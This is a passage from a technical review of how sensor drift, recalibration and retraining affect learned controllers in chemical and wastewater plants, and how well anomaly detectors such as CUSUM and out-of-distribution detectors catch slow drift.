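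*REFIT* (2026) describes an automatic method for a related problem, wearable sensors whose axes swap or reverse when the wearer puts the device on differently. The method compares simple statistics of the raw signals with those from training to identify the kind of change. It then reverses the change in the signals before they reach the model, whose weights stay fixed. It also estimates the model's accuracy without labelled data and decides whether to prompt the user to put the sensor on again. The method restored most of the accuracy lost to re-attachment. Comparing signal statistics would reveal little in the case of the two aeration tanks, because the controllers normally hold both readings around 2.0.

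#### Reordered inputs

A software migration can change the order in which a network receives its inputs, and checks on the DCS tags will not detect the change if every tag is still correct. Many networks identify their inputs only by position. If the old program sent pH, flow and temperature and the new one sends flow, pH and temperature, the network multiplies the flow by the weights meant for pH.

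Engineers can catch this by replaying a few hundred stored inputs through the old and new programs, which should return identical actions. The stored inputs have to come from the DCS side, before the step that puts them in order. Replay works here because a migration is supposed to leave the policy unchanged. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that replaying a sensor log can't show how a changed policy would perform, since different actions would have produced different measurements.

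### Retraining that hides a failing instrument

Automatic retraining can cause the opposite problem by hiding sensor drift. Suppose the recalibrated pH probe starts to drift low by 0.05 a month, and the plant has a model that predicts pH from the caustic dose and the incoming load. An alarm sounds when the prediction differs from the reading by 0.2. With a fixed model, the alarm sounds after four months. If the software retrains the model every month on the latest month's data, each new version absorbs most of the drift so far, and the difference stays below 0.1. The true pH then rises by 0.6 in a year without setting off the alarm.

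The survey *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. Its examples come from robotics. If a camera mount works loose, the remedy is to repair it and recalibrate the camera. If a robot sees a new type of bottle cap correctly but keeps failing to open it, more training may be justified. The survey therefore recommends diagnosing the problem before any retraining, and recording the hardware and software configuration with each observation, action and result. This is engineering advice, and the survey does not measure how often retraining hides a fault.

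Other researchers want controllers to adapt more. *Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after deployment, partly because wear gradually makes even a robot arm doing a repetitive task less accurate. It acknowledges that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal. The self-repairing ensemble of Lemmel and colleagues updates its networks towards their own consensus action at every control step, with no outside check on the sensors.

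In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) simulated a small system whose sensors drifted until the main reading was about 35 per cent too high. A model predictive controller with a fixed model had a lasting tracking error, and a more cautious version stayed within its limits but couldn't remove the error. Their adaptive controller restored accurate tracking by updating its model of the sensors in small steps whenever measurements became improbable.

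The test changed only the sensors. A plant engineer would not know in advance whether the sensors or the process had changed, so the controller could apply a correction to a healthy sensor, or learn a false process model that fits a faulty sensor's readings. The restored tracking would also remove the error that might have prompted someone to inspect the instrument.

Compensation can still be useful until a technician arrives, if the plant records it. When the correction is a separate number, such as +0.3 pH, an engineer can plot it and set a limit beyond which the probe needs attention. Engineers can't do this when the correction is spread over thousands of network weights. Plants can also keep one copy of the model that they never retrain and compare its predictions with the probe's readings. A growing difference could mean that either the probe or the process has changed, and testing the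 probe in a reference solution would show which.

### Management of change

Chemical plants already review modifications through a formal procedure called management of change, which American safety rules require for processes with highly hazardous chemicals. According to J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024), the rule for preventing chemical accidents requires a plant to consider, before making a change, its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time needed and who has to authorise it.

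The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, defines as one that satisfies the design specification. *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a similar exemption for like-for-like replacements in an industry standard for safety systems. The exemption makes sense for a conventional loop, but a learned controller can depend on properties that the specification doesn't mention. A new pH probe with the required range and accuracy may qualify as a replacement in kind even if it takes five times as long to respond. Recalibration only returns an instrument to its specification, so a plant may treat it as routine maintenance and never tell the people responsible for the model.

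*Physical AI* proposes a stricter rule for robot fleets, under which engineers approve a complete configuration instead of a model alone. A release record lists the model's weights, input processing, units, scaling, controller settings and supported hardware, along with each robot's own calibration. Changing any of these can invalidate earlier test results. Engineers first run a new release on a few supervised robots and judge it by criteria fixed in advance.

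A process plant often has only one unit of each kind, so it can't hold most of a fleet back. It could instead handle the pH recalibration in these steps:

1. Return the loop to the DCS and stop collecting training data.
2. Measure the probe's error in reference solutions before adjusting it.
3. After the adjustment, calculate the policy's action for the old and new readings with all other inputs unchanged. In the example, the difference is 12 per cent of valve opening.
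4. Convert the policy's input to the old scale, or correct the earlier records and retrain. Update the setpoints and alarm limits of everything that uses the corrected reading.
5. Record the date and the error in the historian, so that nobody later trains on both periods as if the probe had stayed the same.

Going back to an earlier model requires the same record. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, staff said they could return to their current model if a new one failed. That is a sound precaution as long as the instruments still match the older model. If a technician has recalibrated one in the meantime, the older model will still compensate for that instrument's previous error.

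In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists process models that drift over time as a related risk for operators of critical infrastructure.

Field evidence on how recalibration affects learned controllers is missing. Luo and colleagues recorded a calibration jump but not its effect on control. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the Yokkaichi policy could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, and according to Control Global, the controller has stayed in service through regular shutdowns and maintenance. But Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version of the model started up after a shutdown in 2022. None of these accounts compares the policy's actions before and after an instrument's recalibration. The policy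 may tolerate such changes, the changes may have been small, or engineers may have adjusted the model in time.

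## Why anomaly and uncertainty detectors miss slow drift

A plant can't send a technician to every sensor every day, so engineers would like software to detect when a controller's inputs go wrong. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and scores each new input by how unusual it is. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and the input-checking layer could then return control to the DCS. If the controller's own training data define what is normal, researchers call the detector an out-of-distribution detector. Anomaly detectors find many sudden faults, but slow drift is harder to find because each wrong reading is close to the last one and usually stays within the range of the training data.

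### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the distance from the training average. For one measurement, this is the number of standard deviations between the reading and its average, z = (reading − average)/σ. For several measurements, the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ is the list of their averages in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how closely the measurements move together. The distance is large for unusual combinations of measurements as well as for extreme values. For example, if two measurements have a correlation of 0.95 and both rise one standard deviation above average, D² is about 1. If only one of them rises, D² is about 10.

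A density score measures how few training points lie near the input. It suits data that form separate clusters, such as one for day operation and one for night. A reconstruction score measures the error in an input rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal inputs and rebuild them. An ensemble score measures how much several networks disagree when they predict the same quantity.

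One-step prediction error is the difference between the next measurement and a model's prediction of it from the current measurements and the controller's action. A biased reading also shifts the prediction, so the error can be much smaller than the bias. In the earlier heated-vessel example, a lasting bias of 5 °C left a prediction error of only 1 °C. If the model predicted ten times as often, the error would be about 0.1 °C.

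The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + z − k)

The slack k keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum with the sign of z reversed catches downward changes. The standard example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has k = 0.5 and h = 5. According to the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), setting k to half the shift one wants to detect minimizes the average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

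### A drift of 0.01 standard deviations per sample

Suppose a sensor on a steady, uncontrolled process drifts upward by 0.01 standard deviations per sample. Without noise, its reading would take 300 samples to reach a fixed 3-sigma alarm limit.

Many detectors update their baseline so that seasonal changes don't trigger alarms. If the baseline is the average of the last 100 samples, it follows a drifting sensor about 50 samples behind. When the sensor drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per sample, the reading stays about 0.5 standard deviations from the baseline, which is too small a difference to trigger an alarm however long the drift continues.

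A CUSUM with a fixed reference, a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 stays at zero for the first 50 samples, because the deviation is no larger than the slack. It then adds 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. After 32 more samples the sum is 5.28, so the alarm comes at sample 82, when the sensor is off by 0.82 standard deviations.

None of these detectors catches drift in a controlled measurement that integral action holds at its setpoint. The controller shifts the true value to offset the drift, so the deviation z stays close to zero. If the loop corrects errors within about ten samples, the reading stays only about 0.1 standard deviations above the setpoint while the drift continues. This is below the slack, so the CUSUM stays at zero. Under a policy without integral action, part of the drift does appear in the reading, a fifth of it if the loop gain is 4. The table shows the sample at which each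 detector alarms, ignoring noise.

| Detector | No control | Policy with a loop gain of 4 | Integral action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3-sigma limit | 300 | 1,500 | Never |
| Baseline of the last 100 samples | Never | Never | Never |
| CUSUM on a fixed reference | 82 | 321 | Never |

With the loop gain of 4, the true value has moved by about 2.6 standard deviations when the CUSUM alarms.

Noise makes the fixed limit look better than this, because a single high reading can cross it. On the uncontrolled process, half of such drifts would cross the limit by about sample 90. But an operator couldn't tell that crossing from a false alarm, which a 3-sigma limit produces every 370 samples on average. With the moving baseline, a drift that never stops would only raise the alarm rate from one in 370 samples to about one in 150.

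*DEEDEE* (2025), a detector for reinforcement-learning systems, uses only two features. One responds to changes in a signal's overall level and the other to changes in its short-term shape. The rationale is that most departures from normal take one of these forms. Under integral action, however, a drifting sensor barely changes either feature of the controlled reading. The detector would also need the actuator signal, which the drift does change.

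### Why a confident network can be wrong

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty depends only on its inputs. If a biased sensor reads 2.0 mg/L and the other inputs look normal, the estimate is the same as it would be for a correct reading of 2.0.

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same records, so they can share the same error. Suppose an oxygen sensor read 0.5 mg/L high throughout training, and five networks trained on its readings predict oxygen from air flow and load. For a tank at 1.5 mg/L, they might predict between 1.99 and 2.01 mg/L. Their predictions differ by at most 0.02 mg/L, but all are about 0.5 mg/L too high. More data from the same sensor would bring the predictions closer together without making them more accurate.

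Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, give the general reason uncertainty detectors miss slow drift. Part of a model's error varies from one trained model to another, and part is shared by all of them. The spread of an ensemble can measure only the varying part. If the members differ only in their random starting weights, the spread also leaves out the variation that would come from training on different data.

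The problem appears in an experiment on artificial data with a region where the true function changes quickly and the measurements have almost no noise. The ensemble smoothed over the changes, so its members made the same mistake and their disagreement stayed low. The networks instead modelled the error as noise in the data. The cause was a training penalty that favours simple functions, not a faulty sensor, but an ensemble would handle any shared error in the same way. An engineer who relied on these outputs would conclude that the model was sound and the instrument noisy.

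Collinear data, in which two inputs always move together, can have the same effect. In the earlier example with two thermometers, details such as input scaling gave A nine times B's influence. Five networks with the same scaling might each give A a weight between 0.88 and 0.92. If A then reads 5 °C too high, they close the valve by 8.8 to 9.2 per cent. They differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, although the whole movement is a mistake. If the networks had learned very different weights, their disagreement would have revealed the fault, so it helps to vary the inputs and scaling between networks as well as the starting weights.

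This also limits the protection BCOOLER gets from penalizing disagreement between its networks. The penalty discourages settings that the training data cover poorly, but it would not grow if the main temperature sensor had read 2°F low throughout those data.

### A benchmark with a simulated lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of these detectors. It tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, using one trained policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The detectors learned from 30 normal flights. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step recording, leaving 334 steps to detect it, and the test was repeated 20 times per fault.

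The main measure is a ranking score, the probability that a moment with the fault gets a higher anomaly score than the same moment in a normal flight. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, counted as 334 steps if there is no alarm. The table compares the detector that ranked best with the one that alarmed first.

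| Fault | Best ranking score | Delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest delay (steps) | Ranking score of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Sudden change in the dynamics | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 | 0.899 |
| Gradual drift in the dynamics | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 | 0.799 |
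| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 | 0.533 |

Sudden noise was easy to detect and raised an alarm almost at once. On gradual drift, the best-ranking detector, which used one-step prediction error, scored 0.869 but took 326 of the 334 steps on average, so in most flights it alarmed at the very end or not at all. Mittag and colleagues explain that its threshold was the highest anomaly score from a separate set of normal data. Many anomaly scores during the drift were higher than normal for that moment of the flight but below this threshold. The fastest detector, which compares statistics of a moving window with their normal values, took 81 steps and scored 0.799.

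A short detection delay can be misleading, because any alarm after the fault begins counts as a detection. The fastest detector for delayed readings had a ranking score of only 0.533, so most of its early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began. The best score for this fault was only 0.697, because a delayed reading was normal a few steps earlier.

In this benchmark, the spacecraft's dynamics drifted gradually while its sensors stayed accurate. Over 200 steps, the simulator increasingly exaggerated each movement to imitate mechanical wear. The team also simulated noisy, missing and delayed readings, but added them to recordings of finished flights, so the policy never reacted to them. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well any detector finds a drifting sensor inside a working feedback loop, and that case is probably harder.

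The CUSUM was not the best detector of gradual drift, although its designers intended it for lasting changes. This is probably because a lander's height and speed change throughout a normal flight, so there is no constant average to measure deviations from. The same problem can distort the evaluation of a detector. When Mittag and colleagues compared one detector's late scores with its early scores from the same flight, its average ranking score was 0.90. When they compared its scores with those from normal flights at the same moment, the average fell to 0.54, because most of its apparent success came from scores that rise during any flight. A test on plant data could go wrong in the same way if the faulty period were in summer and the normal period in winter.

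A follow-up suggests that the first results were optimistic. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained ten policies for each of six simulated tasks and tested fifteen detectors. The best score on gradual drift in the lunar lander was 0.729, again from one-step prediction error. Part of the drop from 0.869 may come from including smaller faults. Distance, density, ensemble disagreement and CUSUM all scored between 0.50 and 0.56. Gradual drift made the simulation unstable in three of the six tasks, so the team could test it only in the other three.

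### Real data from Danish treatment plants

In *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2022) looked for sensor drift in the ordinary records of three Danish wastewater plants. The records covered five tanks for 7 to 15 months, with one reading a minute. Four of the seven data sets they obtained were unusable because the logs were missing or the readings were too infrequent.

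The first attempt to label the faults by hand, in the tank that looked easiest to judge, was unreliable. Operators had sometimes changed the control settings instead of calibrating a drifting sensor. One utility didn't treat drift of up to 1 mg/L in its nitrate sensors as a fault. Two of the plants kept calibration logs, but some entries didn't name the adjusted sensor, and no log mentioned changes in control settings.

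Predicting each measurement from the previous one didn't work either. Most of the drift is already in the previous value, so the model reproduces it, as one-step prediction does in the heated vessel. A model that used daily averages of the other measurements also performed poorly, mainly because the control settings kept changing.

Hansen and colleagues settled on the local outlier factor, which compares each day with the 20 most similar of the previous 99 days. Its inputs were the daily averages of flow, ammonium, nitrate and oxygen. Most of the alarms came from real changes, such as high flow. Drift was the main cause of six of the 28 alarms in one tank, one of the 24 in a second tank, and none of the 25 in the other three. In all seven cases, an ammonium sensor was reading too high.

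In the tank with six drift alarms, aeration switched on and off at ammonium limits, whereas PID controllers ran the other four tanks. This is consistent with feedback masking drift, and Hansen and colleagues also say that feedback loops make drift harder to find. The comparison is weak because only one tank used on-off control. The number of drifts the method missed is unknown because the plants had no continuous record of the true values.

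Manual inspection suggested that some nitrate sensors had drifted low, but downward drift triggered no alarms. The plant is meant to keep the outlet concentration low, so a sensor that reads too low looks like good operation. The 99-day window had the same problem as the moving baseline in the earlier example, because drift that entered the window was then treated as normal. Faulty data also came to be treated as normal when an operator changed the setpoint to compensate for a drifting sensor.

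At the plant with two monitored tanks in the on-off tank's building, the incoming water was probably the cause when both tanks gave an alarm at the same time. Removing these alarms raised the proportion of the first tank's alarms due to drift from 21 to 56 per cent, but it couldn't reveal drifts that had caused no alarm.

Hansen and colleagues recommend that plants record every laboratory test, calibration and change in control settings in simple software with fixed menus. They doubt that many utilities will collect enough good data, because staff would need to check and calibrate the sensors systematically for several months, preferably a year, and start again after each major change to the plant. A utility that can do this may already maintain its sensors too well to need the detector. That is a reasonable objection to a detector for routine fouling, but even a careful plant could use one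 in the weeks between checks.

### False alarms and delay

With a lower threshold, a detector finds drift sooner but raises more false alarms. In the Danish data, inspectors could see signs of drift before the score reached the threshold, but lowering the threshold would also have added alarms about high flow. The next table, from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of samples before an alarm when a signal with independent random noise shifts by a constant amount.

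| Shift (standard deviations) | 3-sigma limit | CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts about four times as fast and has fewer false alarms. Even so, a plant that ran it on 50 sensors, each sampled once an hour, would get a false alarm roughly every nine hours, and operators would soon ignore its alarms.

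Raising the threshold adds little delay to the detection of slow drift. With h = 10 instead of 5, the alarm for the drift of 0.01 standard deviations per sample moves from sample 82 to sample 95. By a standard approximation, the average time between false alarms rises from 465 samples to about 70,000. The improvement will be smaller in real plants, because the calculation assumes that each sample's noise is independent of the last, whereas real readings stay high or low for hours as the load changes.

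More seriously, a CUSUM on a fixed reference responds to real changes as quickly as to faults. If a holiday lowers the load and the reading settles one standard deviation away from its reference, it raises an alarm after about ten samples. Letting the reference follow the data removes these alarms, but also the alarms for drift. An engineer can instead subtract the part of the reading that load and temperature explain, as the ammonium detector of Tena and colleagues tries to do, and reset the reference only after someone has checked the sensor. This requires the calibration records that the Danish plants lacked.

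Better calibration of the score also helps. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues replaced the detector's single normal range for the whole episode with a separate range for each moment, which shortened the detection delay by 16 steps and slightly improved the ranking. A treatment plant could similarly use a separate range for each hour of the day. Averaging the score over 20 steps, rather than using single steps, raised the ranking score from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Both results come from tests on four other faults, none of which was gradual drift.

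In the same study, most detectors had thresholds that flagged about 5 per cent of normal steps. At one reading a minute, this would mean 72 minutes of false alarms a day from a single detector. Random alarms at that rate would also appear to detect any fault after 20 steps on average. Engineers should therefore ask for a detector's false-alarm rate before comparing its delay with another's.

No threshold helps if the detector can't rank faulty data above normal data. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala et al., 2026) shows this with monitors that predict when a robot will fail. On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, a fixed monitor's ranking score fell from 0.62 to 0.536 after the robot switched to a new task or a new version of its policy. Moving the threshold could change the number of alarms but not the order of the scores. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run,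 using a human's record of whether the run succeeded, raised the score to 0.656.

The improvement came from information that was not in the monitor's own inputs. For a drifting sensor in a treatment plant, the closest equivalent is the occasional laboratory sample.

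## Fouled and drifting sensors in water and wastewater treatment

Sensors in water and wastewater treatment routinely drift slowly, because the liquids they sit in coat them with film and scale and wear out their electrodes. Samuelsson lists hair, grease, plastic, sludge and chemical deposits among the causes of fouling, but biofilm is the main cause in aeration tanks. The effect of fouling on the reading depends on how the sensor works.

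| Sensor | What it responds to | What alters the reading | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, electrochemical | Current from oxygen that crosses a membrane | Biofilm, worn membrane | Mostly low at Bromma |
| Oxygen, optical | Glow of a coating that oxygen weakens | Biofilm, scratched coating | High at Bromma, low in an earlier experiment |
| Ammonium, ion-selective | Voltage across a membrane | Similar ions such as potassium, film, ageing | Either |
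| pH | Voltage across a glass membrane | Ageing, film | Either |
| Suspended solids, turbidity | Light that particles absorb or scatter | Film or scale on the window, air bubbles | Depends on the optics |
| Chlorine, electrochemical | Current from chlorine at an electrode | Film, scale, changes in pH or flow | Usually low when film blocks the chlorine |

The speed of fouling varies greatly with the season. At Bromma, the optical oxygen sensor reached a bias of 0.3 mg/L in less than a week in summer, while the electrochemical sensor took more than 60 days in winter. The optical sensor's drift also accelerated, after 10 to 14 days in the first three test periods and after about 28 days in the next two. Samuelsson suggests that biofilm covers the optical sensor's small fluorescent spot more easily than the electrochemical sensor's larger membrane. The common practice of cleaning at a fixed interval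 of one or two weeks is therefore too infrequent for some sensors in summer and needlessly frequent for others in winter.

Fouling also grows unevenly across a sensor. *Deep Learning-Enabled Dissolved Oxygen Sensing in Biofouling Environments for Ocean Monitoring* (2026) tested an optical oxygen-sensing film in a laboratory tank full of algae. Over 14 days, a conventional calibration based on a single point of the sensing film gave an average error of 28.2 micromoles per litre, or about 0.9 mg/L. The parts of the sensing film that gave the best readings changed as the algae grew.

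Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *From Data to Decision*, name interference from other ions, fouling and polarisation of the electrode as causes of drift in electrochemical sensors. The voltage of an ion-selective ammonium probe changes by about 59 millivolts (mV) for each tenfold change in concentration, so a constant voltage error multiplies the reading by a constant factor instead of adding a fixed amount. With an error of 10 mV, a true concentration of 1.0 mg/L reads as 1.5 or 0.7 mg/L, depending on the error's sign.

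A film on the window of a light-based sensor raises the reading if the instrument measures how much light the particles remove, but can lower it if the instrument measures scattered light. Chlorine sensors often respond mainly to hypochlorous acid, which makes up about three quarters of the free chlorine at pH 7 but only a quarter at pH 8. A rise in pH can therefore lower the reading even when total free chlorine stays the same. If the instrument corrects for pH, any error in the pH probe carries into the chlorine reading.

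### What cleaning and calibration can repair

Cleaning removes the film, while calibration changes the numbers that convert the signal into a reading. Calibrating a fouled sensor before cleaning it can therefore cause a new error later. If a film makes an oxygen sensor read 0.5 mg/L low and a technician calibrates it without cleaning it, the transmitter adds 0.5 mg/L to every reading. The next thorough cleaning removes the film but leaves the correction, so the sensor then reads 0.5 mg/L high.

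Calibration is only as accurate as the reference measurement. Samuelsson and colleagues put the uncertainty of the laboratory test for suspended solids at ±20 per cent, or ±500 mg/L at a typical concentration of 2,500 mg/L, so even a clean, freshly calibrated sensor could be wrong by that much.

Cleaning can damage a sensor too. Samuelsson cleaned one electrochemical sensor with about 200 bursts of air a day for 11 days, and its response to the bursts gradually changed, probably because the membrane was wearing out. A harsh cleaning liquid made another response much larger.

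Samuelsson used these responses to test the sensors, measuring how long the reading took to reach 63 per cent of its peak after each burst. Because the burst disturbs only the sensor, the method makes it easier to tell a faulty sensor from a changed process. It detected biofilm on the optical sensor once the bias exceeded 1 mg/L, but missed biases of up to 0.8 mg/L in the electrochemical one. The test is therefore more useful for finding badly neglected sensors than for keeping a loop accurate to a few tenths of a mg/L. A double peak often indicated a damaged membrane.

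### Two years of pH sensors in treated urine

The most detailed record of ageing comes from Eawag, the Swiss water research institute. Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, exposed 12 sensors of five types to urine that bacteria had partly converted to nitrate. The experiment lasted 731 days, although some sensors joined late or failed early. On 47 occasions the team moved the sensors into solutions of known pH and recorded two properties:

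voltage = offset − sensitivity × (pH − 7)

A pH sensor should have an offset of 0 mV and a sensitivity of about 59 mV per pH unit. The sensitivity stayed between 54.9 and 62.1 mV per pH unit throughout and mostly followed the temperature. After a year, the offsets had reached at most −25 mV in one commercial type and about −75 mV in two others. The offset of a fourth type shifted by −20 to −45 mV within days, which the manufacturer attributed to the high ammonium concentration.

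*Keeping track of pH sensors in biological wastewater treatment systems*, an earlier report on the same experiment, gives offsets of 59 mV or more within roughly 400 days for some sensor types, an error of about one pH unit. The two papers give opposite directions for the error. In the earlier one, an offset of −59 mV produces a reading of 6 at a true pH of 7, whereas in the later one sensors read up to 8.3. The formula supports the later paper, because a lower voltage means a higher pH.

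The team cleaned the sensors with a sponge before each test, so the offsets reflect lasting changes in the sensors that cleaning alone would not have corrected. Since the sensitivity hardly changed, calibrating at a single pH would have been enough.

#### A drift whose speed keeps changing

Simulated treatment plants commonly use a drift that starts at some moment and then grows in a straight line. When Ohmura and colleagues fitted this model to their data, it placed the start of the drift before the first measurement for nearly every commercial sensor, and it fitted most types poorly. Their preferred model lets the speed of the drift wander at random:

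next offset = present offset + present drift rate

next drift rate = present drift rate + random change

The continuous version is integrated Brownian motion. It allows drift to reverse or pause, as the real drifts did. In one pair of sensors, the offset began to rise again after 480 days in one and 630 days in the other. In four others the drift paused, possibly because the team had added nitrite to the reactor. A plant that had subtracted a fixed amount each month would have started to overcorrect.

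The model can also help schedule maintenance. If a technician knows the offset and drift rate today, the uncertainty in the future offset grows with the elapsed time to the power 1.5, so doubling the interval between calibrations makes this uncertainty about 2.8 times as large. Ohmura and colleagues propose calibrating before the predicted range exceeds the permitted error, but they did not test such a schedule.

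#### Several sensors wrong at once

In the Eawag study, the commercial sensors began to drift as soon as they entered the liquid, and those of the same type drifted in the same direction at similar speeds. These results contradict the assumptions of many fault-detection methods that only one sensor fails at a time and that a new sensor works almost perfectly for a while. In three pairs, the two sensors first differed by 0.1 pH on days 79, 127 and 309, when each was already wrong by more than 0.1 pH. A detector that relies on a difference between paired sensors would have reacted too late.

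The lack of a fault-free period is just as serious a problem for detectors that learn from plant records. Even the first months of data from these sensors would contain drift unless someone had calibrated them often enough to remove it.

Treated urine is far harsher than municipal sewage, with more than 1,000 mg/L of ammonia nitrogen, so sensors in an ordinary plant may drift at different speeds. Their drift probably still has a common cause, since sensors of the same make in the same tank age under the same conditions. Better hardware may eventually reduce the problem. Four prototype sensors showed almost no drift while they worked, but three failed, one within a day.

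### How biased sensors waste air

Such errors harm a plant's operation through its control loops. Samuelsson and colleagues simulated Henriksdal, a Stockholm plant that has the ammonium and oxygen controllers described earlier and another that removes sludge to keep suspended solids at 2,500 mg/L. All of these controllers are conventional. The team biased the ammonium sensor and three oxygen sensors by up to 1 mg/L in either direction, and the solids sensor by up to 500 mg/L. They used a statistical design to reduce the 2,187 possible combinations of bias and inflow pattern to 57 simulations.

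Energy efficiency here is the amount of ammonium the bacteria converted, divided by the sum of the three zones' oxygen transfer coefficients. Biased ammonium sensors, biased solids sensors and variations in flow each lowered this efficiency by 7 to about 25 per cent, and the largest loss came from an ammonium sensor that read 1 mg/L too high.

The abstract attributes these losses to negative biases, which would mean sensors that read too low. The detailed results and the conclusions attribute them to ammonium and solids sensors that read too high, and oxygen sensors that read too low. The control chain supports the second explanation, because an ammonium sensor that reads high pushes the oxygen setpoint towards its maximum of 3.8 mg/L.

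That extra oxygen achieves little. In a common model, the rate at which the bacteria work is proportional to C/(0.4 + C), where C is the oxygen concentration in mg/L. Raising C from 2.0 to 3.8 increases this rate by only 9 per cent. The water also takes up oxygen less readily because it is closer to saturation. If saturation is 9 mg/L, transferring oxygen at the same rate requires a transfer coefficient 35 per cent higher.

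Errors in the solids sensor change the number of bacteria in the plant. If the sensor reads 500 mg/L too high, the controller removes sludge until the true concentration is 2,000 mg/L, leaving fewer bacteria to treat the same wastewater. A sensor that reads too low has the opposite effect, and in the simulation it raised efficiency by about 6 per cent. A real plant may not achieve this gain, because the model does not fully represent the settling tank, which limits how much sludge a plant can hold.

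#### Why nitrogen removal changed less

When the ammonium sensor reads high, the bacteria convert more ammonium to nitrate, but the recirculated water carries surplus oxygen back to the unaerated zones, which slows nitrate removal. A low reading leaves less nitrate to remove because the bacteria convert less ammonium. Total nitrogen removal was best with a bias of −0.5 mg/L, at a true ammonium concentration of 1.5 mg/L, and was slightly worse with a higher or lower bias. An operator who watched only total nitrogen could therefore miss an expensive fault.

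The effects of different biases were mostly additive. The main exception was that an ammonium sensor reading high and an oxygen sensor reading low in the last aerated zone together reduced nitrogen removal by more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger daily swings in the load did not make bias more harmful.

For a plant serving 750,000 people, Samuelsson and colleagues estimate that an ammonium sensor bias of 1 mg/L lasting all year would cost as much in extra electricity as employing eight full-time instrument technicians. The loss in efficiency is larger than the saving they expect from using ammonium control instead of fixed oxygen setpoints. A plant with a badly maintained ammonium sensor might therefore do better with fixed setpoints.

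#### Setpoint limits that allow for drift

A biased oxygen sensor shifts the real setpoint limits, so Samuelsson and colleagues advise engineers to find out which way their sensors usually drift and tighten only the limit that the drift makes harmful. For sensors that drift low, they suggest a lower maximum, for example 1.5 mg/L, which wastes less air but leaves less capacity for peak loads.

They also suggest recording how long the oxygen setpoint stays at its maximum during peaks, because an ammonium sensor that reads high lengthens these periods. A heavier load could also lengthen them, so a long period at the maximum is a reason to take a laboratory sample but not proof of a fault.

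The simulation left out storms, seasonal changes and worn aeration equipment, and kept each bias constant. The percentages are estimates for one plant design, but the direction of each effect follows from the control chain and should be the same in similar plants. It should also be the same if a learned controller replaces the ammonium controller and its reward depends on the same ammonium reading.

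### A Gaussian-process test on a real ammonium sensor

Samuelsson tested a detector on recorded data from Bromma, where an ammonium sensor measured the water before it entered the aeration tanks. The detector used Gaussian-process regression, which predicts a value from similar past observations and gives a range of uncertainty for the prediction. It predicted the total air flow from the amount of ammonium the bacteria converted:

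ammonium converted = water flow × (incoming ammonium − outgoing ammonium five hours later)

If the sensor on the incoming water drifts, the calculated amount of air changes even though the plant's need for it hasn't. The detector raised an alarm when the air flow differed from its prediction by more than two standard deviations.

It flagged 74.5 per cent of the faulty hours and 15.9 per cent of the normal ones. In one stretch of data it mostly distinguished sensor drift from a real fall in ammonium that looked similar. But ordinary linear regression performed equally well, because the relation between air flow and converted ammonium was nearly linear over most of the data. Samuelsson concludes that engineers should compare sophisticated methods with simple ones before adopting them.

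The data selection made the test easier than daily operation. Samuelsson used weekly laboratory results to choose the weeks in which the sensor was most clearly right or wrong, and discarded the unclear ones. Samuelsson also excluded periods of cold weather, heavy rain and unusual sludge concentrations. Even so, the false-alarm rate of 15.9 per cent means almost four hours of false alarms a day. If the sensor were faulty 5 per cent of the time, only about one hourly alarm in five would be genuine.

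### Learned controllers for aeration

Recent studies of learned aeration control have focused on changing loads. In *LSTM-Based Neural Network Controllers as Drop-In Replacements for PI Controllers*, Adil and Vilanova (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate the oxygen and nitrate controllers of a standard simulated plant. The best oxygen network took as inputs the oxygen reading, the setpoint, its own previous action and the flow entering the plant. In a simulated storm, its accumulated oxygen error was 68 per cent lower than the original controller's.

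The tests covered dry weather, rain and storms, but not sensor faults. The error score uses the measured oxygen, so it would not reveal a biased sensor. A network trained to imitate a controller with integral action would probably also mask much of the bias.

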